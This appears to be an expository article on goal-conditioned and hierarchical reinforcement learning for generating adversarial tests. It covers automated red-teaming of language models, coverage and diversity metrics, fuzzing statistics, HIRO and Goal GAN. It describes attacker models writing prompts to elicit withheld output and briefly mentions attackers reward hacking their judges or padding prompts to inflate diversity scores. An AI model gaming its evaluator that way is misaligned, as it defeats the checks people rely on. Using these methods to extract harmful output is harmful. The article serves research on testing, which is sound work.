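# Goal-conditioned and hierarchical reinforcement learning for generating adversarial test cases

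## Adversarial testing, goals and how coverage is measured

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs that make a system fail. The system being tested is called the target, and it may be a driving policy, a game or a language model. The system that produces the test cases is called the attacker. An attacker might test a driving policy by steering the other cars on a simulated road until the policy causes a collision. It tests a language model by writing prompts until the model produces text that its developers trained it to withhold. People also attack AI models by hand, which is called red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse, and says that red teams, unlike fixed benchmarks, can adapt their tests to the system being tested. In automated adversarial testing, a program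 does the search.

A program can run far more tests than a person, but its search tends to narrow. An attacker rewarded for any failure often finds one that works and repeats it, which is known as mode collapse. A developer who fixes that one failure has learned little about the rest. One proposed remedy is to have one component choose which failure to aim for and another learn to produce it. Whether this uncovers a wider range of failures is an empirical question, and the answer depends on who sets the goals, whether the attacker follows them, and what the testers count.

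### Policies, goals and options

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step, the program observes a state s, chooses an action a and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of choosing action a in state s, and training adjusts the policy to increase the average total reward. In the driving test, the state holds the positions and speeds of all the cars, the actions are the steering and braking of one hostile car, and the reward might be 1 whenever the target crashes.

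That reward is the same for a rear-end collision and a side impact at a junction. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes as input a goal g, which describes the outcome to reach, and the reward depends on g too. When g is a side impact, the hostile car gets no reward for a rear-end collision, however easy that would be to cause. The same network is used for every goal, so what it learns about closing in on the target can carry over from one kind of crash to another, and sometimes to a kind not seen in training.

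Long tests often need several skills in sequence, and an option is one such skill packaged for reuse. It consists of a start set (the states in which it may begin), a policy to follow, and a stopping rule, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. Suppose a tester suspects bugs in a game room behind a locked door. The start set contains every state in which the character holds the key, the policy walks to the door and opens it, and the stopping rule ends the option once the door is open or the key is lost. A higher-level policy can then treat "open the door" as a single action and focus its training on what to try inside the room. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher-level policy either picks among options or passes goals to a goal-conditioned policy below it. A goal-conditioned policy with a fixed goal becomes an option once it is given a start set and a stopping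 rule.

### Proposer, achiever and judge

A test system of this kind has three roles. The proposer chooses the goal and can be a person, a fixed list, a sampling rule, or a prompted or trained language model. The achiever is the policy that receives the goal and tries to reach it. In adversarial testing, the achiever is the attacker. The judge is the program or model that decides whether the attacker reached the goal, or whether any failure occurred.

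Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) formalize this arrangement for language models in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. The proposer draws a goal g, the attacker turns g into a prompt p, the target responds with y, and the judge scores y. Training maximizes the attacker's expected score over the proposer's goals. They argue for dividing the work this way because variety and effectiveness are easy to achieve separately but hard to achieve together. Reinforcement learning produces attacks that work, but they are nearly identical. A language model asked for a few hundred goals readily produces varied ones, so it can be a useful proposer even though its own attacks almost never work.

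Some proposers adapt to test results, while others, such as a fixed list, do not. *CART* (2026), a test system for language models, uses Thompson sampling to choose its next risk category. It draws a plausible failure rate for each category based on the results so far, then tests the category with the highest draw. This rule often selects categories with known weaknesses or few previous tests. Researchers use the term "automatic curriculum" when the choice of training goals depends on what the learner can currently do.

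The judge matters more when goals vary, because each goal defines failure differently. Beutel and colleagues have a language model write a criterion for each goal and turn it into a yes-or-no question about the target's response. An attacker may earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the judge without producing the intended failure, which is called reward hacking. This risk grows with the number of criteria that no person has checked.

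A proposer can propose an end (which failure to seek) or a means (how to seek it). For example, "a collision with a cyclist" is an end, while "approach from the target's blind spot" is a means that would also work for many other collisions. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes the harmful behaviour an attack elicits from a language model from how the attack elicits it, and gives its attackers an instruction on both. A guide is an instruction about method that a higher-level policy passes down while the final goal stays fixed.

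Whether a goal is an end or a means can depend on the level of the hierarchy. Reaching a certain junction is an end for the policy that drives there, but only a means for the tester who wants a crash at that junction. The distinction still matters when interpreting results, because new ends add failures to the list, while new means add routes to failures that may already be on it. A system whose upper level sets goals only as means may become much better at producing one failure without ever finding another. Varying only the ends also has a weakness, since Beutel and colleagues found that attackers with varied goals still wrote attacks in much the same style. They added a separate reward for variety of style or tactics.

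### Coverage, diversity, success and adherence

Testers report four quantities that are easy to confuse. Coverage is the share of a defined set of states or failure types that testing has reached. Diversity is how much the test cases differ. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, or sometimes the share of goals reached within a fixed number of attempts. Goal adherence is how often the attacker produces the specific failure it was asked for.

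A coverage score depends heavily on the set of possibilities it is measured against. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the attacker found anything, so six successful prompts, one in each category, would be enough for a full score. Wang and colleagues instead count filled cells in a grid of risk categories and attack styles. This division is finer, but a single risk pursued in several styles fills several cells.

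Diversity can't be measured as a fraction of a known total. The usual method turns each prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and averages the distances between prompts. Wang and colleagues object that a large distance between two prompts does not make them different attacks. Beutel and colleagues added a length penalty because their attackers could raise the diversity score by padding prompts with arbitrary text. The score can also be too low. Ten prompts that share a template and differ only in the requested harm lie close together, but they may expose ten separate failures.

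The success rate is the most widely quoted of the four and the hardest to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured failure rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same. Kaur also shows that a high rate can be worthless as evidence. If a procedure elicits harm with probability 0.9 from both acceptable-risk and elevated-risk models, its outcome does not help distinguish between them.

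Measuring adherence requires a judge that knows the goal, and attacks can have a high success rate with no adherence at all. In one experiment, Beutel and colleagues trained an attacker without goals, using a general moderation classifier as the judge. The attacker succeeded in 96% of attempts by that classifier's standard, with a diversity score of 0.02 compared with 0.24 for simple prompting. When they scored its attacks against the specific goals in the test set, the success rate was zero.

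### How many failure types a test should find

A short formula connects these quantities. Suppose the attacker makes n_g attempts at failure type g, and each attempt produces that failure with probability p_g. One attempt misses with probability 1 − p_g, and if the attempts are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − p_g)^n_g. The chance of finding the type at least once is what remains, so the expected number of types found is

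sum over all types g of [1 − (1 − p_g)^n_g].

Dividing by the number of types gives expected coverage.

With ten failure types and a budget of 100 attempts, a flat attacker, which receives no goal, might succeed 96% of the time but direct 99.1% of its attempts at one type and 0.1% at each of the other nine. Any attempt could land on any type, so n_g is 100 for every type, and p_g is the type's share of attempts multiplied by 0.96. The attacker is almost certain to find the type it targets most. Each of the others has p_g = 0.00096 and about a 9% chance of being found, so together they add about 0.8 to the expected number of types found, bringing it to about 1.8.

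A goal-conditioned attacker might instead make ten attempts at each type and succeed only 30% of the time. It would find each type with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, and so would find about 9.7 of the ten types on average. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts attempts and about 97% if the tester counts goals reached within ten attempts.

A third attacker receives the same evenly spread goals but follows them only 3% of the time. Otherwise it repeats the first type, which it can always produce. Each of the other nine types appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, so the attacker produces about 3.4 distinct types on average.

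| Attacker | Successful attempts | Types found in 100 attempts | Types found in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 96% | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Goal-conditioned, 30% success | 30% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Follows its goal 3% of the time | about 100% | 3.4 | 9.6 |

The shares are invented, but 96% is the success rate of the attacker without goals described above, and Beutel and colleagues measured an adherence of 0.03 for attackers that received goals and trained over several successive attempts. In the example, the attacker with the lowest success rate finds the most. The right-hand column shows that more attempts can partly make up for poor adherence. A tenth of the third attacker's attempts aim at each rare type and 3% of those produce it, so 0.3% of all its attempts produce that type, about three times the flat attacker's share. The flat attacker would need about 3,600 attempts to match what the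 goal-conditioned one finds in 100.

Spreading attempts across types increases the expected number of types found because each further attempt at the same type adds less. After n attempts at a type, one more adds p_g(1 − p_g)^n to the expected number. At 30% success, the first attempt at a type adds 0.3 and the eleventh adds less than 0.01.

Two assumptions in the example favor the goal-conditioned attacker. First, the attacker has a complete list of types. If the proposer had known only five of the ten, twenty attempts at each would almost surely have found those five, but any others only by accident. Second, the attempts are independent, which they would not be if the attacker kept trying the same trick. In the extreme case, where the first attempt at a goal determines the result of all later ones, a 30% success rate finds an average of three of the ten types instead of 9.7. The variety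 of an attacker's methods therefore affects coverage, even when someone else supplies its goals.

### When nobody knows the full set of failures

In practice, testers seldom have a complete list of failure types against which to calculate coverage. Finding no failures also tells testers little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's failure to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, because bugs often evade detection. Kaur gives an example in which 520 test prompts produce no harmful response, and the true rate of harm is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. This result multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence either way.

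*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the statistics ecologists use in species surveys to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program. Each input corresponds to one captured animal, and its species is whatever the tester wants to count, such as the path the input takes through the code or the kind of error it triggers. Two quantities describe a test campaign after n inputs. Species coverage is the number of species found divided by the number that exist. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input belongs to a species not yet seen.

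The second can be estimated without knowing how many species exist. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking Enigma codes, is f1/n, where f1 is the number of species seen exactly once. A species with probability p contributes p(1 − p)^n, on average, to the chance that the next input is new, because it must be absent from the first n inputs and then appear in the next. Its expected contribution to f1/n is p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is only slightly larger, so the estimate is close on average but a little high.

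*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same ratio as a conservative bound for deciding when to release software. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate was higher than the true value on average (0.293 versus 0.277). But it was at or above the true value in only 53% of individual samples, so the ratio from one small sample is not a guaranteed upper bound.

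Böhme's main illustration is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on an image library. After 12 hours, AFL had generated 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once and 70 exactly twice. The estimated discovery probability was 447 divided by 63.6 million, or about one new path per 142,000 inputs. To estimate species coverage, Böhme used Chao1, a formula from ecology that estimates the number of unseen species from the number seen once and the number seen twice. This gave a coverage of 77.6%, which implies about 6,400 paths in total. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. Measured against that later total, coverage at 12 hours was about 91%.

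Discovery probability and coverage can both be low at the same time. Suppose the flat attacker in the example has found only one of the ten types, the one it produces most often. The chance that its next attempt reveals one of the nine missing types is 9 × 0.00096, which is under 1%, so an engineer who watched only that number would stop testing at 10% coverage.

The estimate depends on the sampler as much as on the target. Böhme states that all such claims hold only within the fuzzer's own search space. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas add that the ratio estimates how many users will meet an unknown defect only when the reports come from users. With reports from a fuzzer, it reflects the machine's randomness and has no bearing on how people use the software. If the attacker has collapsed, a low value is mostly a result of that collapse.

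The estimate also depends on identifying species correctly. Böhme cites a study in which expert taxonomists were right only 60% of the time about whether two photographs showed the same species of bumblebee. A judge that sorts a language model's failures into types faces a comparable task. Splitting one type into several inflates the count of types seen once, while merging different types leaves some uncounted.

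A more serious problem is that Good–Turing assumes each species keeps the same probability throughout, whereas a fuzzer like AFL adapts its search. It keeps every input that reached something new and produces variations on it, which makes neighbouring species more likely. In the image-library run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at around 3,000 shortly before the six-hour mark, but then AFL reached a new region and the count rose sharply. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators built for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially understate the remaining risk when the search adapts. An engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

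Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, note that the bias can go in either direction and propose a partial correction. They divide the campaign into periods short enough that the probabilities hardly change, shuffle the order of the tests within each period, compute an estimate for each period and extrapolate the trend. On four of five programs, this predicted the future discovery rate with at most a tenth of the error of the standard ecological method.

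A separate error arises when one test reveals several things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a first test that touches 23 pieces of code. All 23 have then appeared in exactly one test, so the Good–Turing ratio is 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece, which gives a ratio of 1 here and never more than 1. The same correction would suit tests of a language model in which a single response breaks several rules.

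Attackers trained by reinforcement learning adapt more thoroughly than AFL does. Their policy changes with every update, and a proposer such as the one in *CART* changes its choice of goals as results come in. A reward for novelty moves them even further from the assumption of independent draws from a fixed distribution. Böhme's framework excludes any tester designed to reach something new with every input, because a species' probability drops to zero once the tester has found it. Every species then appears exactly once, and f1/n stays at 1 until there are no species left to find. An attacker rewarded for differing from its own past attempts approaches this case. Freezing both the attacker and the distribution of goals after training, then drawing a fresh batch of independent tests, restores the assumption, but the resulting estimate applies only to that frozen attacker.

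## Simulated robots: what a hierarchy adds to exploration

Much of the evidence on choosing goals separately from pursuing them comes from simulated robots that must cross a maze or push a block. These robots face the same difficulty as an attacker, because reward is rare and undirected trial and error seldom reaches it.

### What options were meant to offer

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced options so that a program could plan and learn in units larger than a single movement. Suppose an agent in state s starts option o, which runs for k steps, collects reward r along the way and stops in state s′. If the agent chooses as well as it can from then on, the value of starting the option is

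Q(s, o) = E[r + γ^k · max over o′ of Q(s′, o′)].

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the exponent k applies it once for each step the option takes. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of an immediate one. A single action is an option with k = 1. When k is larger, the equation links s directly to a state k steps away, so a single update carries information about a reward back across all k steps.

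Sutton and colleagues showed the effect on a grid of four rooms, with two handwritten options per room that each led to a doorway. When the program planned with single actions, each pass extended the accurate values one cell further from the goal. With the doorway options, every cell had an accurate value after two passes. That goal was itself a doorway, so an option could lead directly to it. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the task, and a mixture of options and single actions needed four passes.

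In the learning experiments, agents with options reached the goal much sooner even in their first episode. An agent that has never found the goal has no reward to learn from, so this early gain must come from how the agent moves, not from faster updates.

Options can speed up learning, but they do not raise the best achievable performance, because the best policy over single actions is at least as good as any policy over options. The speedup could come from a hierarchy learning more from the same experience or collecting better experience.

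### How HIRO works

HIRO, a system that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) presented in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, learns both levels of the hierarchy and needs no handwritten options. It controls a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. Every c steps, the high-level policy observes the state s_t and outputs a goal g_t, which is a desired change in the positions of the ant's body and limbs. The low-level policy moves the joints, and its reward at each step is

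−‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖,

the negative distance between where the ant is and where it should be. After each step, HIRO recalculates the goal as s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}, which keeps the target in the same place while the ant moves. The high-level policy learns from the reward of the task itself, summed over the c steps. The high level is therefore the proposer, the low level is the achiever, and the distance formula is the judge.

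The low level earns reward for approaching any target, so it starts learning before the ant has ever completed the task. The high level is harder to train because it learns from stored experience, and a goal that failed with an earlier low-level policy may work with the current one. HIRO therefore updates the goals in its stored experience. It considers ten candidates (the original goal, the movement that actually followed, and eight random variations on that movement) and keeps the one that would make the current low-level policy most likely to repeat the recorded actions. Training without this correction went fairly well on easier tasks but clearly worse on the hardest ones.

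Over ten runs of 10 million steps each, HIRO's best policies succeeded 99% of the time in a U-shaped maze, 92% when the ant had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. A single policy without a hierarchy made almost no progress. But this comparison changes several things at once, including how often the agent makes decisions, what those decisions mean and what the low level is rewarded for.

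### Separating exploration from training

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, investigated which of these differences mattered. They used four ant tasks: the U-shaped maze, a corridor blocked by a movable obstacle, and two tasks in which the ant must push a small block to a target, one of them in a maze. All three hierarchical methods could do well on these tasks, while flat agents barely progressed, even with multi-step rewards, where an agent updates its estimates from the total reward over several steps instead of one. They then tested four explanations for the hierarchical methods' advantage.

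| Claimed benefit | Reasoning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Training over longer steps | Episodes look shorter to the high level, so reward information travels back faster | Helps, but only by bringing in multi-step rewards |
| Exploring over longer steps | The ant keeps heading somewhere instead of jittering | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |
| Training on meaningful actions | A change of position predicts future reward better than a joint torque does | Negligible |
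| Exploring with meaningful actions | Random target positions move the ant around, while random torques make it twitch | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |

Longer steps could help exploration because they take a randomly moving agent farther from its starting point. An agent that takes n unit steps in independent random directions typically ends up about √n away. If it keeps each direction for c steps, the distance is about √(cn). After 100 steps, an agent that changes direction every step is typically about 10 units away, and one that changes every ten steps is about 32 units away.

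HIRO normally uses c = 10 both for collecting experience and for training on it. Nachum and colleagues varied the two values separately. For training, any value above 1 was enough, and larger values showed no consistent advantage. For collecting experience, keeping each goal for more steps tended to help on three of the four tasks and made no difference in the maze. Even with a new goal at every step, the hierarchical agent often made progress where flat agents made none, so how long each goal was kept could not fully explain the advantage.

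Next, they trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one, with 30% of its training data drawn from the hierarchical agent's experience and 70% from its own. With multi-step rewards over three steps, the shadow agent matched the hierarchical agent on every task except the maze, where it did slightly worse. It had only joint movements to learn from, so it should have failed if hierarchies succeed because their high-level actions are easier to learn from. A flat policy could evidently learn these tasks once the hierarchical agent had found the useful experience.

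The last experiment replaced the hierarchical agent with two simpler ways of exploring. Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy to earn the task reward and another to reach randomly drawn positions. At regular intervals, it picks one of them to control the ant, choosing the second 20% of the time. Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task reward and switches control to a random one at regular intervals. Explore & Exploit matched the hierarchy on every task except pushing a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble matched it on every task except the blocked corridor. Both usually did much better when a policy kept control for several steps.

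The paper's main conclusion is that most of the benefit of hierarchy was better exploration. But Explore & Exploit still has a proposer and an achiever. Its proposer is a random process that learns nothing, so its results show only that the agent could do without a *learned* choice of goals on three of the four tasks, not that it could do without goals. Switching Ensemble is stronger evidence against the need for goals, because it has none. Keeping the policies in separate networks did matter. Performance fell consistently when they shared a single network with several outputs, and it fell most for HIRO and Explore & Exploit.

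The study covers four related tasks, with five runs per method, and notes that other hierarchical designs or environments might give different results. It measures success at reaching one target location. An agent can find one distant reward without visiting most of the places it could reach, so these results are only indirect evidence about coverage.

### Cover time: exploration measured as coverage

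*Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) relates more directly to coverage. It treats the environment as a graph whose points are states and whose lines are the possible moves between them. An agent that has not yet found any reward wanders this graph at random. The expected cover time is the average number of steps the agent needs to visit every state, which in testing terms is 100% coverage, from the least favourable starting state. It is also an upper bound on the average time the agent needs to find a reward hidden in any one state.

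Calculating which options would reduce cover time the most is very hard, so they work with an upper bound instead. For a graph of n states, the expected cover time is at most about

n² ln n / λ₂,

where λ₂, the algebraic connectivity, measures how tightly the graph hangs together. Two regions joined by one narrow passage give a low λ₂ and a high bound. The calculation of λ₂ also yields a number for every state, the Fiedler vector, which in effect lays the states out along a line with neighbours close together. The algorithm takes the two states at the ends of that line and creates an option in each direction between them. It then adds the new connection to the graph and repeats. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) contrasts these covering options with eigenoptions, an earlier method based on the same kind of calculation, which can produce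 many options in a single round.

A corridor of five states, numbered 1 to 5, shows the effect. An agent that moves at random needs 16 steps on average to visit all five if it starts at state 1, and 20 if it starts in the middle, the worst starting point. The algorithm's first pair of options joins states 1 and 5, which turns the corridor into a ring and reduces the average to 10 from any start. This figure follows the theory in counting the option as one step, although the agent actually walks four steps through the states in between. Joining states 1 and 3 instead makes exploration slower than it is without options.

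| Options added to the corridor | Average from state 1, each option one jump | Average from state 1, every move counted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Between states 1 and 5 | 10 | 6.4 |
| Between states 1 and 3 | 19.1 | 22.7 |

The shortcut between states 1 and 3 gives the agent another way back to its starting point, so it circles there longer before reaching the far end. Adding a connection can therefore increase the expected cover time, which Jinnai and colleagues relate to Braess's paradox, originally a result about road networks. Their algorithm guarantees a better upper bound on the expected cover time, provided that λ₂ is not a repeated value, but it does not guarantee a shorter cover time.

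In an experiment on a four-room grid, eight covering options reduced the expected cover time from 1,094.8 steps to 672.0. Eight eigenoptions reduced it to 695.9, so most of the gain came from having well-placed options of either kind. The first few options helped the most. In a larger maze, agents that built such options as they learned found the goal reliably, but an agent with only single actions did not find it.

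The proposer here is a formula that needs the graph of states but neither rewards nor examples of failure. In some experiments the agent received the complete graph. In others it built a partial graph from its own exploration, so the options could connect only states it had already seen. A tester looking for unknown failures has no complete graph, and connecting known states quickly does not by itself reveal new states.

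### When options get in the way

The harmful shortcut in the corridor is one case of a general problem. Sutton and colleagues warned in 1999 that options can slow planning "if used indiscriminately", because each added option must also be evaluated. Nachum and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Jong, Hester and Stone, which found that options improved exploration only when people designed them specially, using much prior knowledge about the task. Most of the other gains came from reusing stored experience, which a flat agent can do equally well.

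Learning the options instead of designing them creates another difficulty. In their 2018 paper on HIRO, Nachum and colleagues report that the option-critic, which trains options and the policy above them together, often degenerates so that either every option stops after a single step or one option runs for the entire episode. Researchers have had to add penalties or rewards during training to prevent this.

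Both outcomes follow from what the training rewards. If every option earns only the task reward, a single option that completes the whole task is already optimal, and the reward doesn't push the others to differ. Options that stop at every step also lose no reward, because the higher level can choose again each time and a flat policy can be optimal. Either way, the hierarchy behaves like a flat policy, a problem that resembles mode collapse in an attacker. HIRO avoids both outcomes by fixing how long the low level pursues each goal and giving it a different reward for each one.

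Even options that work can hurt performance if the agent must always finish them. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) points out that when the high level picks a bad subgoal, the low level pursues it without regard to the final goal. Sutton and colleagues' remedy is for the agent to compare the value of continuing with the value of switching at each step, and to switch when that is better. More recently, Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separated the loss caused by being unable to switch while using a policy from the loss caused by having learned it under that restriction. In their experiments, fixing each problem brought a separate improvement. An agent can therefore commit to long options while exploring and drop those commitments when it uses the learned policy.

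### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 study concerned agents that gather their own experience. Much recent work is offline: the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never explores. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, observe that hierarchical methods still have a large advantage in this setting, which suggests that exploration is not the only benefit of hierarchy. On recordings of an ant in a large maze, a hierarchical method called HIQL reached 90% success, compared with 16% for a flat policy trained from the same kind of value estimates.

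Part of the reason is that distant goals give a weak learning signal. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the reward for arriving is 1. For a goal 500 steps away, one step of progress changes the expected value by less than 0.0001. For a subgoal 25 steps away, it changes the value by about 0.008, over a hundred times as much. Small errors in the estimates are therefore far less likely to hide which action is better. Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by giving a flat policy the clearer estimates from nearby subgoals. Its success rate rose to 55%, still well below the hierarchy's. They attribute the rest of the gap to the recordings, which contain many good examples of reaching nearby places but few of reaching distant ones.

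Their method first trains a policy on nearby goals only, then trains a single flat policy to copy it, giving more weight to subgoals that bring the final goal closer. The flat policy succeeded about as often as HIQL in the large ant maze (90% against 91%) and more often in the giant one (73% against 65%). With a simulated humanoid in a giant maze, it succeeded 35% of the time against HIQL's 12%. So the hierarchy's training approach mattered, but the finished agent did not need two levels. When the ant had only camera images of the giant maze, both methods did poorly, at 10% and 6%, while a flat method that uses no subgoals reached 47%.

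In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) ruled out a shortage of data as the explanation. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four very long tasks, including moving eight cubes with a robot arm, and removed test goals that the recordings might not prepare an agent for. Four standard flat methods still could not solve all four tasks. Multi-step rewards helped on many of them, and a two-level policy helped on a different set. Only a method that combined both made real progress on all four, and it did not master them. The 2019 study also found multi-step rewards important, but here the two-level policy helped in ways that multi-step rewards did not.

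In *HorizonFlow* (2026), removing the upper level of a planner for maze-like navigation tasks hurt performance more than replacing the lower level with a simple imitation policy. The flat version had three training runs, compared with eight for the others, and lacked the kind of subgoal training Zhou and Kao used, so this finding does not contradict theirs. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies another advantage, which is that an agent can reuse what it learned from good recordings of one place in similar places where the recordings are poor. The 2019 study did not test this form of transfer.

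The offline results therefore limit the 2019 finding to agents that collect their own data. Most trained attackers do, and for them the newest large experiment supports the finding. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained agents for 40 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game that takes successful human players tens of thousands of turns. Their high-level policy sets the weights on five rewards, such as those for revealing new parts of the map, climbing back up a level or eating, instead of choosing a place to reach. The low-level policy then pursues that mixture for between 1 and 128 steps. Each weight has three settings, which gives 243 combinations. The hierarchy learned more slowly than the alternatives at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead.

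Matthews and colleagues then checked whether the gain came from planning further ahead. They varied how heavily the high level discounted distant rewards and found little effect. Even a high level with a short planning horizon beat a flat agent with a much longer one. Adding more kinds of reward generally improved their method, while an earlier method that treats each reward as a separate option got worse with more options. From these results they infer that the benefit probably comes from exploration, although they did not run a shadow agent to isolate it.

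They also counted how often each agent reached particular landmarks, which measures coverage more closely than a total score does. The game's dungeon branches early on. A plain flat agent entered the side branch in fewer than half of its games, probably because it always went down and never turned back. A flat agent with a bonus for climbing entered it far more often but rarely got deep into the main branch. Only the hierarchical agent visited both regularly. The flat agents may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers tried each bonus alone and all of them together but could not test all 81 combinations of bonus sizes. However, no fixed combination could change the weights in the middle of a game, as the high level did.

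## Mazes and robot tasks: teachers that learn to set goals

HIRO's high-level policy learns from the reward of a single task, so it chooses goals that help the ant complete that task. A tester who wants wide coverage needs an achiever that can reach many goals on request. To train one, researchers have built proposers that choose goals based on how difficult those goals currently are for the achiever. Papers on these methods usually call the proposer a teacher and the achiever a student.

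Difficulty matters because a student learns from differences between its attempts. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the student makes four independent attempts. If all four fail or all four succeed, the rewards are equal, so the student has no reason to prefer the actions in one attempt to those in another. At a success rate of 50%, the four attempts include both a success and a failure 88% of the time. At 1% or 99%, this happens only 4% of the time.

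### Learning from a missed goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) lets an agent learn from failed attempts by storing each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the agent actually reached. For example, a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

They illustrate this with a row of on-off switches that the agent must set to a given pattern, flipping one switch at a time. The agent receives a reward of −1 after every move that does not produce the pattern. Suppose there are three switches, all off (000), and the goal is to turn them all on (111).

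| Move | Switches afterwards | Reward if the goal is 111 | Reward if the goal is 010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the second | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip the first | 010 | −1 | 0 |

Every move earns the same reward under the original goal, so the agent learns almost nothing until the goal is changed to 010, which makes the same three moves a success. Reaching 010 teaches the agent about the switches, and this also helps it reach 111. A standard learning algorithm solved this task with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible settings. With hindsight relabelling, it solved the task with up to 50 switches, which have about a million billion.

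The results were similar for a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a given position. The algorithm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling but could not learn any of them without it. Using a bonus for visiting new states instead of relabelling helped only a little, and only on sliding. Relabelling helped even when the goal was the same in every episode, although learning was faster when the goals varied. The best replacement goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode. *Next-Future* (2025), which uses a different rule to choose replacement goals, did better than earlier relabelling methods on seven of eight robot-arm tasks.

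Relabelling requires that the goal affect only the agent's choices, not how the world responds. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two further assumptions of the standard method: each goal has a yes-or-no reward, and a known function gives the goal that each state achieves. A driving test can meet these conditions. If a hostile car tries to cause a side impact and causes a rear-end collision instead, the program can store the attempt as a successful rear-end collision. To do this, the judge must identify which failure occurred, not just whether the requested one did. If there is no crash, the attempt can only be relabelled as safe driving, which teaches the attacker little about causing crashes.

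Relabelling also does not choose which goals the agent attempts. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that relabelling still relies on random exploration to reach the goals that matter, and that the chance of reaching them falls exponentially with their distance from the start. One remedy is to restart the agent from a distant state it has already reached. Another is to choose goals just beyond what it can do.

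### Goal GAN: generating goals of medium difficulty

In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a network called Goal GAN to choose such goals. They count a goal as suitable if the current policy reaches it between 10% and 90% of the time. In each round, a generator network turns random numbers into goals, such as positions in a maze. The policy practises on two thirds new goals and one third old ones, which keeps it from forgetting what it has learned. The program then labels each goal as suitable or not. A second network, the discriminator, learns from these labels to recognize suitable goals, and the generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator rates highly. Before the first round, the generator learns to imitate the positions that an untrained policy reaches.

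The researchers tested this on a simulated ant, in the open and in a U-shaped maze. They scored the policy by its average chance of success over all reachable positions, which they call coverage. Goal GAN raised coverage faster than drawing goals uniformly at random, which wasted most of the training on goals that were impossible or still too hard. Adding a reward for getting closer to the goal did not make random goals work, because the ant learned to stand still. In a simpler maze with several branching paths, where the agent was a point, coverage with Goal GAN rose from 1.4% after the first round to 53% after ten and 98% after a hundred.

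This experiment isolates the proposer's effect well because it changed only the source of goals and kept the policy and its training algorithm the same. A version of the generator that ignored the difficulty labels did worse, so the labels contributed to the gain. The result need not conflict with the 2019 ant study by Nachum and colleagues, in which randomly drawn goals usually worked about as well as learned ones. That study used the goals to gather experience for one task, while Florensa and colleagues scored the policy on every goal.

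The generator was imprecise, with only about 20% of the training goals at a suitable difficulty at any time, yet learning was nearly as fast as with an idealized method that drew random goals and discarded every unsuitable one. The labels were also rough, since most were based on four attempts or fewer. A goal with a true success rate of 10% fails four times in a row 66% of the time, and the program then labels it too hard.

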